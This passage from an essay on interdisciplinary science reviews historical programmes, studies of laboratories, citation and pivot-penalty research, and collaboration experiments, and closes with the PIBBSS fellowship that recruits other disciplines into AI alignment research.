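| Problem | Regulation in animals, machines and societies | Human behaviour as a whole | Structure of large molecules; how phages multiply and bacteria mutate | Choices that contradict expected utility |
| Shared method | None that all participants used | Hull's postulates and learning experiments, after 1935 | X-rays, isotopes, ultracentrifuge; standard phages | Choice experiments and formal economic models |
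| Training of newcomers | No regular training | Seminars for young researchers at Yale | Fellowships and the phage course | Small grants and summer schools |
| Acceptance by the receiving field | Engineers and neuroscientists used particular tools | Many psychologists for about two decades, few other social scientists | Geneticists and biochemists, after some friction | Many economists, after long argument |

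Human relations is the most instructive of the four because after 1935 it had a shared method, long-term funding and excellent training, and these were apparently not enough. The institute chose a theory to unify its members before it had a problem that all their disciplines recognised, and its training spread the theory's mistakes along with its strengths. The phage course, by contrast, spread a counting technique that stayed useful after Delbrück's hopes for new physics had failed.

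Biochemists accepted molecular biology even though they resented the newcomers, whom one biochemist described as "biochemists practising without a licence". They already wanted to know how cells make proteins, so they could not ignore a good answer. Economists likewise already cared about gambles and savings. Cybernetics had a wide scope, but Stark still got results once he had a pupil to measure, as did Laughlin with a fly's eye.

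Four cases chosen with their outcomes already known are not enough to show that a defined problem causes success. With so few cases, almost any difference between them will seem to explain the result. The programmes also ran in different decades, and their fields were not equally ready for such work. For example, many biologists were already looking to chemistry when Weaver arrived, while no social science of the 1930s had anything as dependable as an X-ray photograph to borrow.

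One counterexample is Weaver's support for Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist at the University of Chicago who applied mathematics to problems such as cell division and nerve conduction. Few biologists used the results. The size of the bets may also matter, since any of Weaver's first 39 projects could have produced a success that people would remember, while May ended up relying largely on one theory. A historian would have to trace what became of Weaver's forgotten grants to find out whether he was good at choosing projects or simply funded many of them.

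## What comparisons of research organizations and publications show

Four programmes are too few to settle what makes interdisciplinary research succeed, so sociologists have compared larger numbers of research organisations, including respected ones that made no famous discoveries. Others have analysed millions of publications, most of them little known.

### Biomedical laboratories that made repeated discoveries

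The sociologist J. Rogers Hollingsworth and his colleagues studied about 200 biomedical research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States to find out why a few made major discoveries repeatedly while others rarely made any (Hollingsworth, *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, 2002).

They identified the discoveries mainly through prizes. A discovery counted if it won a Nobel Prize in medicine, a chemistry Nobel for work relevant to medicine, or one of several other major awards. Hollingsworth also included discoveries that had come close to winning a Nobel, either because the committees had shortlisted them or because they had received ten nominations in any three years. He could do this only up to 1940, because the committees keep their more recent records secret. The team then worked out where the scientists had done the research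 and credited every organisation involved.

The comparison group consisted of organisations with a reputation for excellent science whose researchers had seldom made a major discovery. In these organisations, the team looked closely at laboratories run by members of national academies. This was sensible, because a comparison with mediocre laboratories would mostly have shown that talented scientists make more discoveries.

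The organisations that made repeated discoveries could hire people and start new lines of research without satisfying an outside authority or a discipline's norms, and they could change direction quickly. They had a moderate range of specialties, with experts in each who met often at journal clubs and over meals. Their leaders saw where research was heading, raised money and criticised people's work without discouraging them. They also tended to give permanent posts to scientists who already had broad interests. In the comparison group, Hollingsworth more often found sharp boundaries between departments and central control of budgets and research programmes. Some organisations had so many fields that people could not communicate across them, which he called "hyperdiversity". All these problems were greater in large organisations.

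The Rockefeller Institute in New York, later Rockefeller University, made more major biomedical discoveries than any other organisation, although it was fairly small. Its first director was Simon Flexner, who later objected to Warren Weaver's grants for a new biology. Flexner clearly accepted mixing fields, since his own institute did not organise research by discipline. Unlike a university, it had no students to teach and could ignore whole subjects. It was also lucky that senior American professors thought the new institute too risky and turned it down, because Flexner instead hired what one of his scientists called a "motley group", many of them immigrants. Hollingsworth thinks this helped, because they had worked in several countries and fields and had no ties to the established American departments.

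Part of Hollingsworth's result follows from his definitions. He defined a major discovery as a new way of thinking that is highly useful to scientists in diverse fields. That definition favors laboratories that mix fields, and it might exclude a result that transformed a single specialty. His reliance on prizes reduces the problem, because a Nobel committee can reward work that matters mostly to specialists. The problem is worse for hyperdiversity, which means diversity so great that people cannot communicate effectively, so his study could not have found it harmless. He also did not say how many fields are too many, which a director planning a new institute would want to know.

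The researchers also knew which organisations had won the prizes when they judged whether a leader had been supportive or a staff well integrated. And success can produce some of these features, since a laboratory with two Nobel Prizes will find it easier to gain autonomy and attract people with broad interests.

### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

Britain's Medical Research Council opened the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge in 1962. It grew out of a small unit the council had set up in 1947 for Max Perutz, an Austrian chemist whose earlier work the Rockefeller Foundation had helped fund. Perutz wanted to find the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, by passing X-rays through crystals of it. The X-rays make a pattern of spots on film. The brightness of the spots gives the strength of the scattered waves but not their relative timing, which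 is needed to calculate where the atoms are. In 1953 Perutz recovered the timing by attaching mercury atoms to the protein and comparing the patterns with and without them. He had his first rough picture of the molecule in 1959, 22 years after he started.

Scientists at the laboratory have since won about a dozen Nobel Prizes, and people have studied why. The historian Soraya de Chadarevian, in *Designs for Life* (2002), links its rise to post-war government funding and its founders' skill in negotiating for support, as well as to their science. In a 2024 *Nature* article on the laboratory's management, Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig emphasised long-term funding and constant exchange between the biologists and the engineers who built their instruments. Perutz gave much of the credit to the canteen, which his wife Gisela managed for more than twenty years.

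This fits Hollingsworth's list well, but the fit may be weak evidence, because writers chose the laboratory for its prizes and many laboratories with good canteens have won none. Patient funding is easier to defend as a cause, because we can say what would have happened without it. A funder that demanded a structure within three years would have stopped Perutz long before 1959. But the same patience would have been wasted on many other projects, and in 1937 a funder could not reliably tell which ones.

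### Small groups with varied neighbours

Most of Hollingsworth's cases came from an earlier period of science. Heinze, Shapira and colleagues (2009), in *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research*, looked at more recent work in nanotechnology and human genetics. They collected more than 400 nominations of creative scientists from 185 experts and combined these with lists of prizewinners. They then chose twenty achievements, half by researchers in Europe and half by those in the United States, and conducted 44 interviews to learn how the achievements came about.

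Most of the groups had about six to eight researchers at the time of the main achievement, and some had only two or three. Heinze and colleagues judged small size highly influential in fifteen cases and somewhat influential in another four. Leaders of small groups can still take part in the research instead of spending their time on administration, as leaders of large groups do. One interviewee said he had not done an experiment in seven years.

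A small group cannot contain every skill it needs, and the successful groups usually worked in larger organisations where they could find other specialists and equipment nearby. One scientist said of the walk to the electron microscope, "Within three minutes I change from chemistry to physics to biology." Nearby colleagues supplied breadth and technical help, but when these researchers wanted to discuss their own problem in detail, they usually went to a group somewhere else, sometimes a competitor. An institute that puts people working on the same question in one building may therefore be bringing together researchers who would have found each other anyway.

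Core funding from the institution, which a leader could move to whatever looked promising, also helped to some degree in fifteen of the twenty cases. Ordinary grants were a poor substitute because reviewers wanted preliminary results, which a newcomer to a field does not have. One leader said it took five years to build enough credibility in a new field to win grants there.

Heinze and colleagues disagree with Hollingsworth, whom they read as saying that individuals should specialise and the organisation should combine their knowledge. The creative scientists they studied were broad themselves, and several had changed fields, for instance from chemistry to optics. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Hollingsworth's 2002 paper also favours recruits with broad interests.

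A more serious weakness is that all twenty cases were successes. Nobody counted the groups of seven that had flexible money and interesting neighbours but achieved little. A much larger comparison, which did include failures, gives some support for small groups. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. But people may choose a small team because they already have an unusual idea, so shrinking a large team would not necessarily make it more original.

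Many universities have tried to create these conditions. The sociologists Erin Leahey and Sondra Barringer compared American research universities in 2020 by their structural commitment to interdisciplinary research, which includes dedicated centres. Universities with greater commitment had more interdisciplinary research activity but not higher measured quality. The measure may have missed improvements that take longer to appear. Still, the result makes sense in light of the laboratory studies, because a university can open a centre in a year, but its staff need longer to get into the habit of talking to each other or to become experts in a second field.

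### The cost of leaving one's own field

Bringing disciplines together usually means that some people have to work outside the one they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, measured what happens to them, using 25.8 million papers. Their measure, pivot size, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far a new paper departs from its author's earlier work. They calculate it from the journals in the reference lists:

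pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a lists how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal, and b does the same for the new paper. The product a · b multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds up the results, while |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors (the square root of the sum of the squared counts). Suppose a neuroscientist's earlier papers contain 40 references to a neuroscience journal and 30 to a psychology journal. Three possible next papers would score as follows:

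| Next paper | Neuroscience journal | Psychology journal | Machine-learning journal | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the earlier work | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Applies some of it to neural networks | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.52 |
| Leaves it behind | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

For the middle paper, a · b is 40 × 30 = 1,200, because the two lists share only the neuroscience journal. Both vectors have length 50, so the pivot size is 1 − 1,200/2,500 = 0.52.

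Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the most-cited 5% in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Hill and colleagues call this difference the "pivot penalty". They found it in nearly every field and also among patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Some of the gap reflects differences between researchers who change fields and those who stay. A researcher whose work is going badly has more reason to switch, and might have written poorly cited papers in either field. Comparing papers by the same author removes fixed differences in ability. When Hill and colleagues made this comparison, the penalty shrank but did not disappear.

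A comparison within one career still can't rule out that people change direction when they run out of ideas. The analysts therefore looked at scientists who had built on a paper that was later retracted because its results were wrong or fraudulent. The retraction gave these scientists a reason to change direction that was unrelated to their own performance. Compared with similar researchers who had not relied on a retracted paper, they moved farther from their earlier work, and the impact of their new papers fell.

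This is better, though not conclusive, evidence of cause. A retraction can damage the reputation of a whole topic, and scientists who built on the false result have lost the time they spent on it. Both could lower these scientists' citations even if they never moved. Forced movers also have less chance to choose a promising destination than someone who has been reading about another field for years.

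The COVID-19 pandemic pulled, rather than pushed, scientists from many fields into the same urgent subject. The new papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues used the usual hit rate of the journals that accepted them. This expected rate was lower the farther the authors had moved from their earlier work, for COVID papers as for others.

In these data, the penalty also appeared in teams with new co-authors, in large teams and in teams with funding. Organizers of a fellowship that pairs newcomers with specialists should therefore probably not expect the pairing alone to make up for what the newcomers don't know. A partner who knows the new field can still prevent particular mistakes, as a sociologist did for Mark Newman when he began to study social networks at Santa Fe.

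*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review commissioned by The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of new research, praised the data but criticised the paper for giving too little attention to the benefits of moving. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals in place of fields. This substitution matters most for general journals such as *Nature*. A physicist who turns to genetics but still cites *Nature* will appear to have moved less than she has, while a chemist who switches to a new chemistry journal will appear to have moved more.

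### Papers that mix fields

Researchers can do interdisciplinary work without pivoting. A biophysicist who has cited biology and physics journals in the same proportions for twenty years has a pivot size near 0, yet all her papers are interdisciplinary. The pivot penalty is therefore weak evidence of how well interdisciplinary papers do.

Early studies gave mixed evidence on whether interdisciplinary papers are cited more. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact*, took all the papers from 2000 in a large database and calculated what share of each paper's references went to journals in other disciplines. They found no clear overall relationship between that share and citations. Papers with very low or very high shares were cited relatively little, however, which suggests that some mixing helps and too much hurts. They also noted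 that researchers in some disciplines cite far more papers than researchers in others, so an author who draws on one of those disciplines may gain citations merely because its researchers notice the work.

Part of the difficulty is that a paper can be interdisciplinary in several ways. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* (Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este, 2015) separated three of them: the number of disciplines in the references (variety), how evenly the references are spread among them (balance), and how different the disciplines are from one another (disparity). Suppose two papers each have 40 references to neuroscience, statistics and physics, divided 34, 3 and 3 in the first paper and 14, 13 and 13 in the second. They have the same variety, but the second is much better balanced. In the four fields studied, variety raised citations while balance and disparity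 lowered them, so the first paper would be expected to receive more citations.

Brian Uzzi and colleagues had found something similar in 2013 in 17.9 million papers. They checked which pairs of journals each paper cited together and how unusual each pair was. Papers that relied mainly on very conventional pairs but added a few unusual ones were the most likely to be highly cited, at about twice the average rate.

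Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, were more optimistic about distant fields. They examined 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers and measured the citation impact of those that drew on a given pair of subdisciplines. Such papers gained impact on both sides for about 70% of the pairs and lost on both for only 3.3%. This contradicts the finding on disparity. The two teams used different samples and statistical methods, and Larivière himself had found no overall benefit six years earlier, so the result evidently depends heavily on the choice of measure.

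The relationship between interdisciplinarity and citations also varies by field. *Beyond citation-based metrics* (2026) measured each paper's interdisciplinarity by the meaning of its text and analyzed 19 disciplines separately. More interdisciplinary papers received clearly more citations in mathematics, history and biology. There was no clear effect in physics or economics, and the relationship was negative in geology. An average across all of science hides these differences, and they provide little evidence about a young field like AI alignment.

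### Reviewers, grants and disciplinary depth

Citation studies usually begin with published papers, so they leave out manuscripts that journals rejected. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) used records of 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, from a publisher of science and technology journals. It measured the mix of fields in each manuscript twice, once from the title and abstract and once from the references.

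The two measures had opposite associations with acceptance. According to *Study* (Hindi, 2025), a University of Michigan article about the research, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between manuscripts) in the mixing of references was associated with a 0.9-point higher chance of acceptance. The same increase in the mixing of topics was associated with a 1.2-point lower chance. These effects are small enough that an author could reasonably ignore them when deciding what to work on. Mixed topics did not hurt a manuscript's chances if its references were also highly mixed, and journals that describe themselves as interdisciplinary were more favorable to both kinds of mixing.

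Misha Teplitskiy suggests that a topic that spans fields has to please several audiences, while references from several fields bring in more information. Reviewers may also be able to recognise superficial borrowing. An author who claims to use a theory from physics but cites hardly any physicists may have borrowed only its terms. The data can't distinguish this explanation from Teplitskiy's, because they show what authors cited, not how well they understood it.

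The most direct evidence on disciplinary depth, meaning expert command of at least one field, comes from a study of research funding. *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact* (Park, Maity and colleagues, 2023) linked 350,000 grants from 164 agencies in 26 countries to 1.3 million papers that acknowledged them. Interdisciplinary grants tended to produce interdisciplinary papers, and interdisciplinary papers generally had high impact. But interdisciplinary grants produced fewer papers than disciplinary grants, and the interdisciplinary papers they supported had much less impact than those supported by disciplinary grants.

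Simple averages can produce these seemingly contradictory findings. In an invented example, disciplinary papers average 20 citations, while interdisciplinary papers average 30 if a disciplinary grant funded them and 16 if an interdisciplinary grant did. With equal numbers from each type of grant, interdisciplinary papers average 23 citations, more than disciplinary papers, even though those from interdisciplinary grants average fewer. Park and colleagues report this pattern. Highly interdisciplinary papers did best when they came from deeply disciplinary grants, and they did well both in their core disciplines and in more distant fields. Combining several similar disciplinary grants worked particularly well.

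In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues added that neither grant size, the form of collaboration, nor a warmer reception within the core disciplines explained the result. They concluded that interdisciplinary research needs deep disciplinary expertise, which agrees with much of the other evidence. Papers with lopsided reference lists and papers with Uzzi's conventional core are both based in one field and borrow from others. The pivot penalty falls on researchers who have left their field. An economist who writes about supervising AI systems with theory she has used for years keeps most of her expertise, but she gives up much of it if she begins to train neural networks herself.

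The studies that agree are not fully independent. Dashun Wang worked on the grants study and the pivot study, and Benjamin Jones worked on the pivot study and the 2013 study of journal pairs. More importantly, almost all of this research uses reference lists to infer what knowledge went into the work and citations to infer its quality. If citations systematically undervalue work that crosses fields, the studies will share that error.

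### Late and rare successes

An evaluator who counts citations as soon as a grant ends may undervalue the most interdisciplinary papers. *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) reports that highly interdisciplinary papers take longer to reach their citation peak, and that when the peak comes extremely late, it is higher than that of comparable disciplinary papers.

Careers show a similar delay. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, analysed 44,419 grants that Britain's seven research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. Researchers with an interdisciplinary record were more central in collaboration networks and more often linked groups that had little other contact. Their work did not have higher impact straight away, but they were more successful at winning funding in the long run. The data cover only people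 who won grants, so they omit anyone who tried an interdisciplinary career and never got funded. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, found that among nearly 900 scientists at research centres, those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. A department that bases promotions on the number of papers would therefore register their lower output but not their additional citations.

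Novel work is also riskier. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported in 2017 that papers that cited new combinations of journals varied more in their success than other papers. The novel papers were more likely to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run, but not within the first few years. The average result for novel work can therefore look discouraging even when the best results are exceptional.

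Hit rates also don't measure how far a paper exceeds the threshold. John Hopfield's 1982 paper on memory in neural networks, which helped him win a Nobel Prize in 2024, counts as one hit, the same as a paper that barely reaches the top 5%. Large pivots look like a bad investment for a funder that wants as many well-cited papers as possible. But a funder that wants to move a method from one field to another has less choice, because someone from one field has to learn enough about the other. Hopfield did this after years of work on biological problems, so his move from physics to neuroscience was less sudden than it is usually described.

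Selection is still the hardest problem to eliminate from these comparisons. Agencies don't award disciplinary grants at random, and a scientist who wins several is probably well established and has the reputation and freedom to try something unusual on the side. Controlling for grant size would not account for that. Interdisciplinary grants may also go to harder problems, or to groups that have never worked together and spend the first year learning each other's vocabulary. A funder that responded to Park and colleagues by closing its interdisciplinary programmes might lose those projects. A few organisers of scientific events have avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning who meets whom.

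## Experiments on bringing researchers from different fields together

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, tested how much a chance meeting affects whether two scientists collaborate. The experiment was part of a grant program with an $800,000 fund. Early in 2012, about 400 researchers from Harvard University and its hospitals came to one of three evening events on medical imaging. Anyone who wanted a share of the fund had to attend an event or apply with someone who had.

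Each evening the experimenters randomly divided the guests among four rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so the main advantage of sharing a room was having 90 minutes to talk.

Applications were due about a month later. Of the roughly 26,600 pairs who had attended on the same evening, 52 applied together. The rate was 0.16% for pairs in different rooms and 0.28% for pairs in the same room, an increase of about 75%. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would probably have done so anyway, so the result depends on about eight extra pairs. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but in their main table the effect is significant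 only at the 10% level.

The effect was stronger for pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. The published figures imply the following rates:

| | Different rooms | Same room |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 9 of about 2,380 pairs (0.38%) | 11 of about 820 pairs (1.3%) |
| Different clinical areas | 24 of about 17,590 pairs (0.14%) | 8 of about 5,880 pairs (0.14%) |

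Sharing a room more than tripled the rate for pairs in the same clinical area and made no difference for pairs in different areas. The counts are too small for much confidence in the exact rates, but nothing in them suggests that the evening brought distant specialties together. However, people in the same clinical area could come from different disciplines, because Boudreau and colleagues coded the area from the medical problem that each person proposed to study. A physicist who develops scanners could be in the same area as a neurologist. In nine of the 19 same-room pairs, one person was an imaging specialist and the other a clinician, and some of these pairs may have had different skills but planned to study the same disease.

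The World Bank's *Co-authorship has become increasingly common in economics* calls the result interesting but warns that measuring effects on pairs raises issues the study doesn't fully address. One possible problem is displacement. If a guest teams up with someone from her own room instead of another room, the same-room rate rises and the other rate falls, although the total number of partnerships is unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues think competition for partners was slight, because people could join any number of applications as co-investigators.

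### Small groups at Scialog conferences

In a room of 40 people, who talks to whom depends a lot on chance. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American funder, uses much smaller groups at its Scialog conferences, where about 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones spend three days on a topic such as energy storage. The organisers assign everyone to discussions of about ten people and to half-hour sessions of three or four. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and apply for seed money.

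*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied four of these conferences, with 254 participants and 4,897 possible pairs. Pairs who teamed up had spent 63% more time together than pairs who did not, with time in smaller groups weighted more heavily.

An algorithm chose groups that mixed methods and disciplines, so the assignment was not random. However, the algorithm produced many schedules with almost equal scores, and the organisers could have picked any of them. For one conference, Zajdela and colleagues compared the real schedule with 2,500 alternatives. The eventual teammates had more time together in the real schedule than in over 99% of the alternatives, and the few exceptions all had the same small groups as the real schedule. If contact made no difference, the teammates should have had about as much time together in the alternatives as in the real schedule.

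Among pairs who did not already know each other, sharing a small group multiplied the odds of forming a team by 8.7, from 0.017 to 0.15. This effect is much larger than the Harvard one, probably because three or four people in a half-hour session can hardly avoid talking to one another, and because Scialog participants chose their partners from the people present. At Harvard, two-thirds of the applications included only one person from the symposium.

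Neither time together nor earlier acquaintance had a significant effect on whether a team's proposal won funding. The groups influenced who worked together, but there is no evidence that they improved the proposals. Three of the six authors worked for RCSA, which had an interest in showing that its format works, and they deserve credit for reporting this result.

In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) studied teams of three and found 52 among about 114,000 possible combinations of three people. They divided the length of each session by the number of people in it, so half an hour in a group of three counted as 10 minutes. Ten such minutes were associated with 22 times the odds of forming a team if all three people were present, and 2.4 times the odds if only two of them had met. They did not compare alternative schedules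 this time, and they say that their results are not causal evidence.

During the pandemic, RCSA moved its conferences online. A later study of 573 participants compared five online Scialogs with four in-person ones. According to RCSA, conferences of similar size produced teams about equally well in both formats, but the online ones were only about half as good at building a community. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) reports that assigned sessions mattered more online, while informal contact mattered more in person. Online participants had no shared meals, and few wanted to join a virtual "happy hour" after a day of video calls.

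At the online conferences, 80% of participants submitted a proposal, compared with 88% at the in-person ones. The conferences were not randomly assigned to a format, and other differences between them could explain the gap. The online ones lasted two days instead of three, gave participants an extra week to write proposals and took place during a pandemic.

### What happened after the meetings

A joint application does not always lead to joint work. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the Harvard participants' publications for six years. Their data covered 306 people, forming 15,817 pairs, who had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face.

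Lane and colleagues traced ideas using the keywords that librarians and computer programs assign to medical papers. Suppose a radiologist had published on a keyword before the event and a cardiologist had not. If the cardiologist published on it afterwards, that counted as a transfer. On average, sharing a room had no clear effect on these transfers, joint papers or how often two people cited each other.

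Transfers increased between people whose earlier work shared 3 to 11 keywords. Among such pairs who did not talk at the event, about 4.1% of later keywords counted as transferred, which is the baseline for matches that happen without a conversation. Among those who talked, the share was about 7.7%, a difference of roughly six keywords per scientist. Pairs with fewer or more shared keywords showed no clear gain.

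The paper's abstract also says that scientists who interacted wrote 1.2 more papers together when they had some overlapping interests. This figure applies only to pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, 1.9% of the total, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6. By the same method, pairs in the same area who talked wrote about one fewer joint paper and cited each other about three fewer times. Lane and colleagues suggest that people in the same field may start to see each other as competitors.

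These numbers are hard to take literally. Most people in a room never spoke to each other, so Lane and colleagues had to scale up the effect of sharing a room about eightfold to estimate the effect of a conversation. As a result, their model predicts −2.2 citations between people in the same area who talked, which is impossible. The conclusion of their earlier working paper on the same data, *Engineering Serendipity* (2019), seems safer. That paper found that similarity had no direct effect on joint publication, although pairs who had applied for the grant together were more likely to publish together later.

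One evening may be too short. An Innovation Lab lasts five days, during which facilitators help researchers from many fields form teams and write proposals. Organisers usually judge these events by counting the teams. For example, *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design* (Bennett and Xiao, 2026) reports that more than ten interdisciplinary teams formed at a conference of over 200 people. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many of those researchers would have found new partners anyway.

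In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the University at Buffalo randomly assigned 95 early-career medical researchers either to an Innovation Lab or to a comparison group that continued its usual activities at home. One lab was about opioid misuse and the other about helping people keep up healthy habits. Both went well by the usual standard. Participants formed 12 teams, seven of which won small pilot grants, and 77% of those who answered a survey on the last day agreed that the lab had met its goal of forming new collaborations. Participants' enthusiasm faded over the following year.

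The comparison with the control group was disappointing:

- **Readiness to collaborate.** Questionnaires asked about the benefits of and barriers to collaboration and about openness to other disciplines. The two groups did not differ significantly at any follow-up.
- **Co-authors.** The number of people with whom each participant published grew in both groups between the 18 months before the lab and a similar period after it. It did not grow significantly more in the lab group.
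- **Grant submissions.** Lab participants reported more submissions in the following year, but only when the analysts counted missing answers as zero. More people in the control group had stopped answering, so this method could make them look less active than they were. Among the 54 people with complete answers, the averages were 3.4 and 2.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These null results may have arisen because most volunteers already scored near the top of the readiness scales, leaving little room to improve. The trial was also large enough to detect only medium or large effects, and a new team may need more than two years to publish. But the co-author count has an advantage over the Harvard measure because it includes everyone a person publishes with. If lab participants merely swapped old partners for new ones, the total would not rise, which is consistent with the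 Buffalo findings.

### Laboratories with new neighbours

Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris created conditions similar to an experiment few scientists would agree to, in which the experimenter chooses their neighbours for years. Between 1997 and 2014, the campus's laboratories moved in five waves as workers cleared the buildings. The laboratories often had little notice and little say in where they went.

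*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used these moves as a natural experiment. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. Catalini compared each pair's joint papers before and after its move, and used pairs whose situation had not changed to account for general trends. Joint work became 3.5 times more likely when two laboratories began sharing a building, but it was still rare, with only 0.4% of all pairs on campus publishing together in an average year.

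Joint work began to increase two or more years after the laboratories moved, so a one-year study would have missed the change. It did not increase before the moves, which suggests that laboratories had not arranged to be near partners they already had in mind.

In Paris, most of the effect came from laboratories that had previously used different keywords and cited different papers, whereas at Harvard contact mainly helped people in the same clinical area. This may be because the Harvard researchers had a month to write an application, which made it easier to work with someone whose problem was already familiar, while neighbouring laboratories in Paris had years to learn about each other's work. Similar laboratories in Paris had also probably met already at conferences. But the estimate for dissimilar laboratories is significant only at the 10% level, and the estimates for similar ones are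 too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect.

Separating neighbouring researchers did not clearly reduce their joint work, which is mildly encouraging for fellowships and visiting institutes. But they gradually stopped citing the same literature, so they may keep working together while losing touch with each other's fields.

Laboratories that worked together after becoming neighbours were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter. They also seem to have produced more papers in the least-cited quarter, though that result is less certain, and Catalini could not observe abandoned projects. Overall, the share of laboratories' campus collaborations that involved another laboratory fell during the moves. New neighbours worked together more, but not enough to make up for the lost work with laboratories farther away.

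### What a trial of borrowed ideas would need

None of these studies, which ran from a few weeks to several years, measured whether the ideas people exchanged were sound. Two scientists could base six papers on a mistaken analogy and still be counted as a successful collaboration. A cardiologist who starts using an imaging term may have adopted a technique or only the word. And given the pivot penalty, a partnership that takes people far from their own field could make their work worse.

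To test borrowed ideas directly, an organiser would need a list of problems in the receiving field and, for each problem, a test of success that everyone accepts before the work starts. The organiser would then randomly assign each problem to a group that includes specialists from another field or to a group of the same size drawn only from the receiving field. Both kinds of group would need equal time and money, since extra time or funding could otherwise explain any difference in results.

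Randomly assigning whole groups also makes displacement easier to detect. Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018) describe such a trial at the University of Florida in *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*. They matched research communities that had similar interests and productivity but no shared projects, then randomly chose one community from each match. In each chosen community, they offered money to two researchers who had not recently worked together, to see how the new collaboration affected the whole community.

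Assessors would compare each method with the best simpler alternative on new data, without knowing which kind of group had produced the method. They would count abandoned projects as failures. Years later, they would check whether people outside the original groups still used the method.

The number of groups needed depends on how common success is. For a conventional trial, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of groups of each kind is about

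n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Suppose that 2% of ordinary groups and 4% of mixed groups produce a method that others still use after ten years. The trial would then need about 1,140 groups of each kind, which probably no funder would pay for. But if 20% of ordinary groups and 40% of mixed groups beat the simpler alternative in the first test, about 80 of each would be enough. These rates are invented, but they show why a trial should include an early technical test, which in a field like machine learning might take only months.

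Recruitment would be difficult too. In the Buffalo trial, more than half of the people who started an application gave up at the consent form, which explained that chance would decide who attended. The Buffalo researchers suggest offering a grant competition open only to people who complete the study, whichever group they are in. A programme that already turns away good applicants, as an alignment fellowship might, could run a trial more cheaply by filling some of its places by lottery and following those who lose the draw as a control group.

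## Programmes that bring other disciplines into alignment research

Several programmes now recruit physicists, biologists, economists and others to work on alignment, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the organisers' own reports. The best documented is PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship that began in 2022. The organisation that runs it has since shortened its name to Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

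### The argument behind PIBBSS

Part of alignment research concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist. Researchers can't study these systems directly, but they can study brains, evolving species, markets and legal systems, which also behave in complex and sometimes intelligent ways. The organisers of PIBBSS bet that people who have spent years on such systems know things that also apply to AI, if someone checks where the comparison fails. In its first call for applicants, PIBBSS gave its aim as "knowledge transfer".

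The fellowship pays researchers from other fields to work on a project for about three months, usually with an alignment researcher as mentor. It does this because few alignment researchers have time to learn ecology or neuroscience properly, and most ecologists have no reason to learn about alignment.

The organisers worried from the start about shallow analogies and relied mainly on the pairing of fellow and mentor to catch them. The fellow would notice a misuse of the source field, and the mentor would notice if an idea did not fit AI. This works only if whoever notices the problem is willing to tell the other that the summer's project rests on a bad analogy.

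### The first cohort

The fellowship had 121 applicants in 2022. About 40 were interviewed and 20 became fellows, with 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from the brain sciences and three from biology. The rest were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Only four of the 20 had taken part in technical discussions of AI risk before, so the organisers ran a six-week reading group first.

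Afterwards PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the fellows had made interesting progress. Readers could not check this, because the organisers did not discuss individual projects in detail. When a commenter asked why there were no links, the organisers replied that much of the work was still unpublished and that some of it was meant mainly to inform a mentor. They called the shortage of written results one of the programme's main failures.

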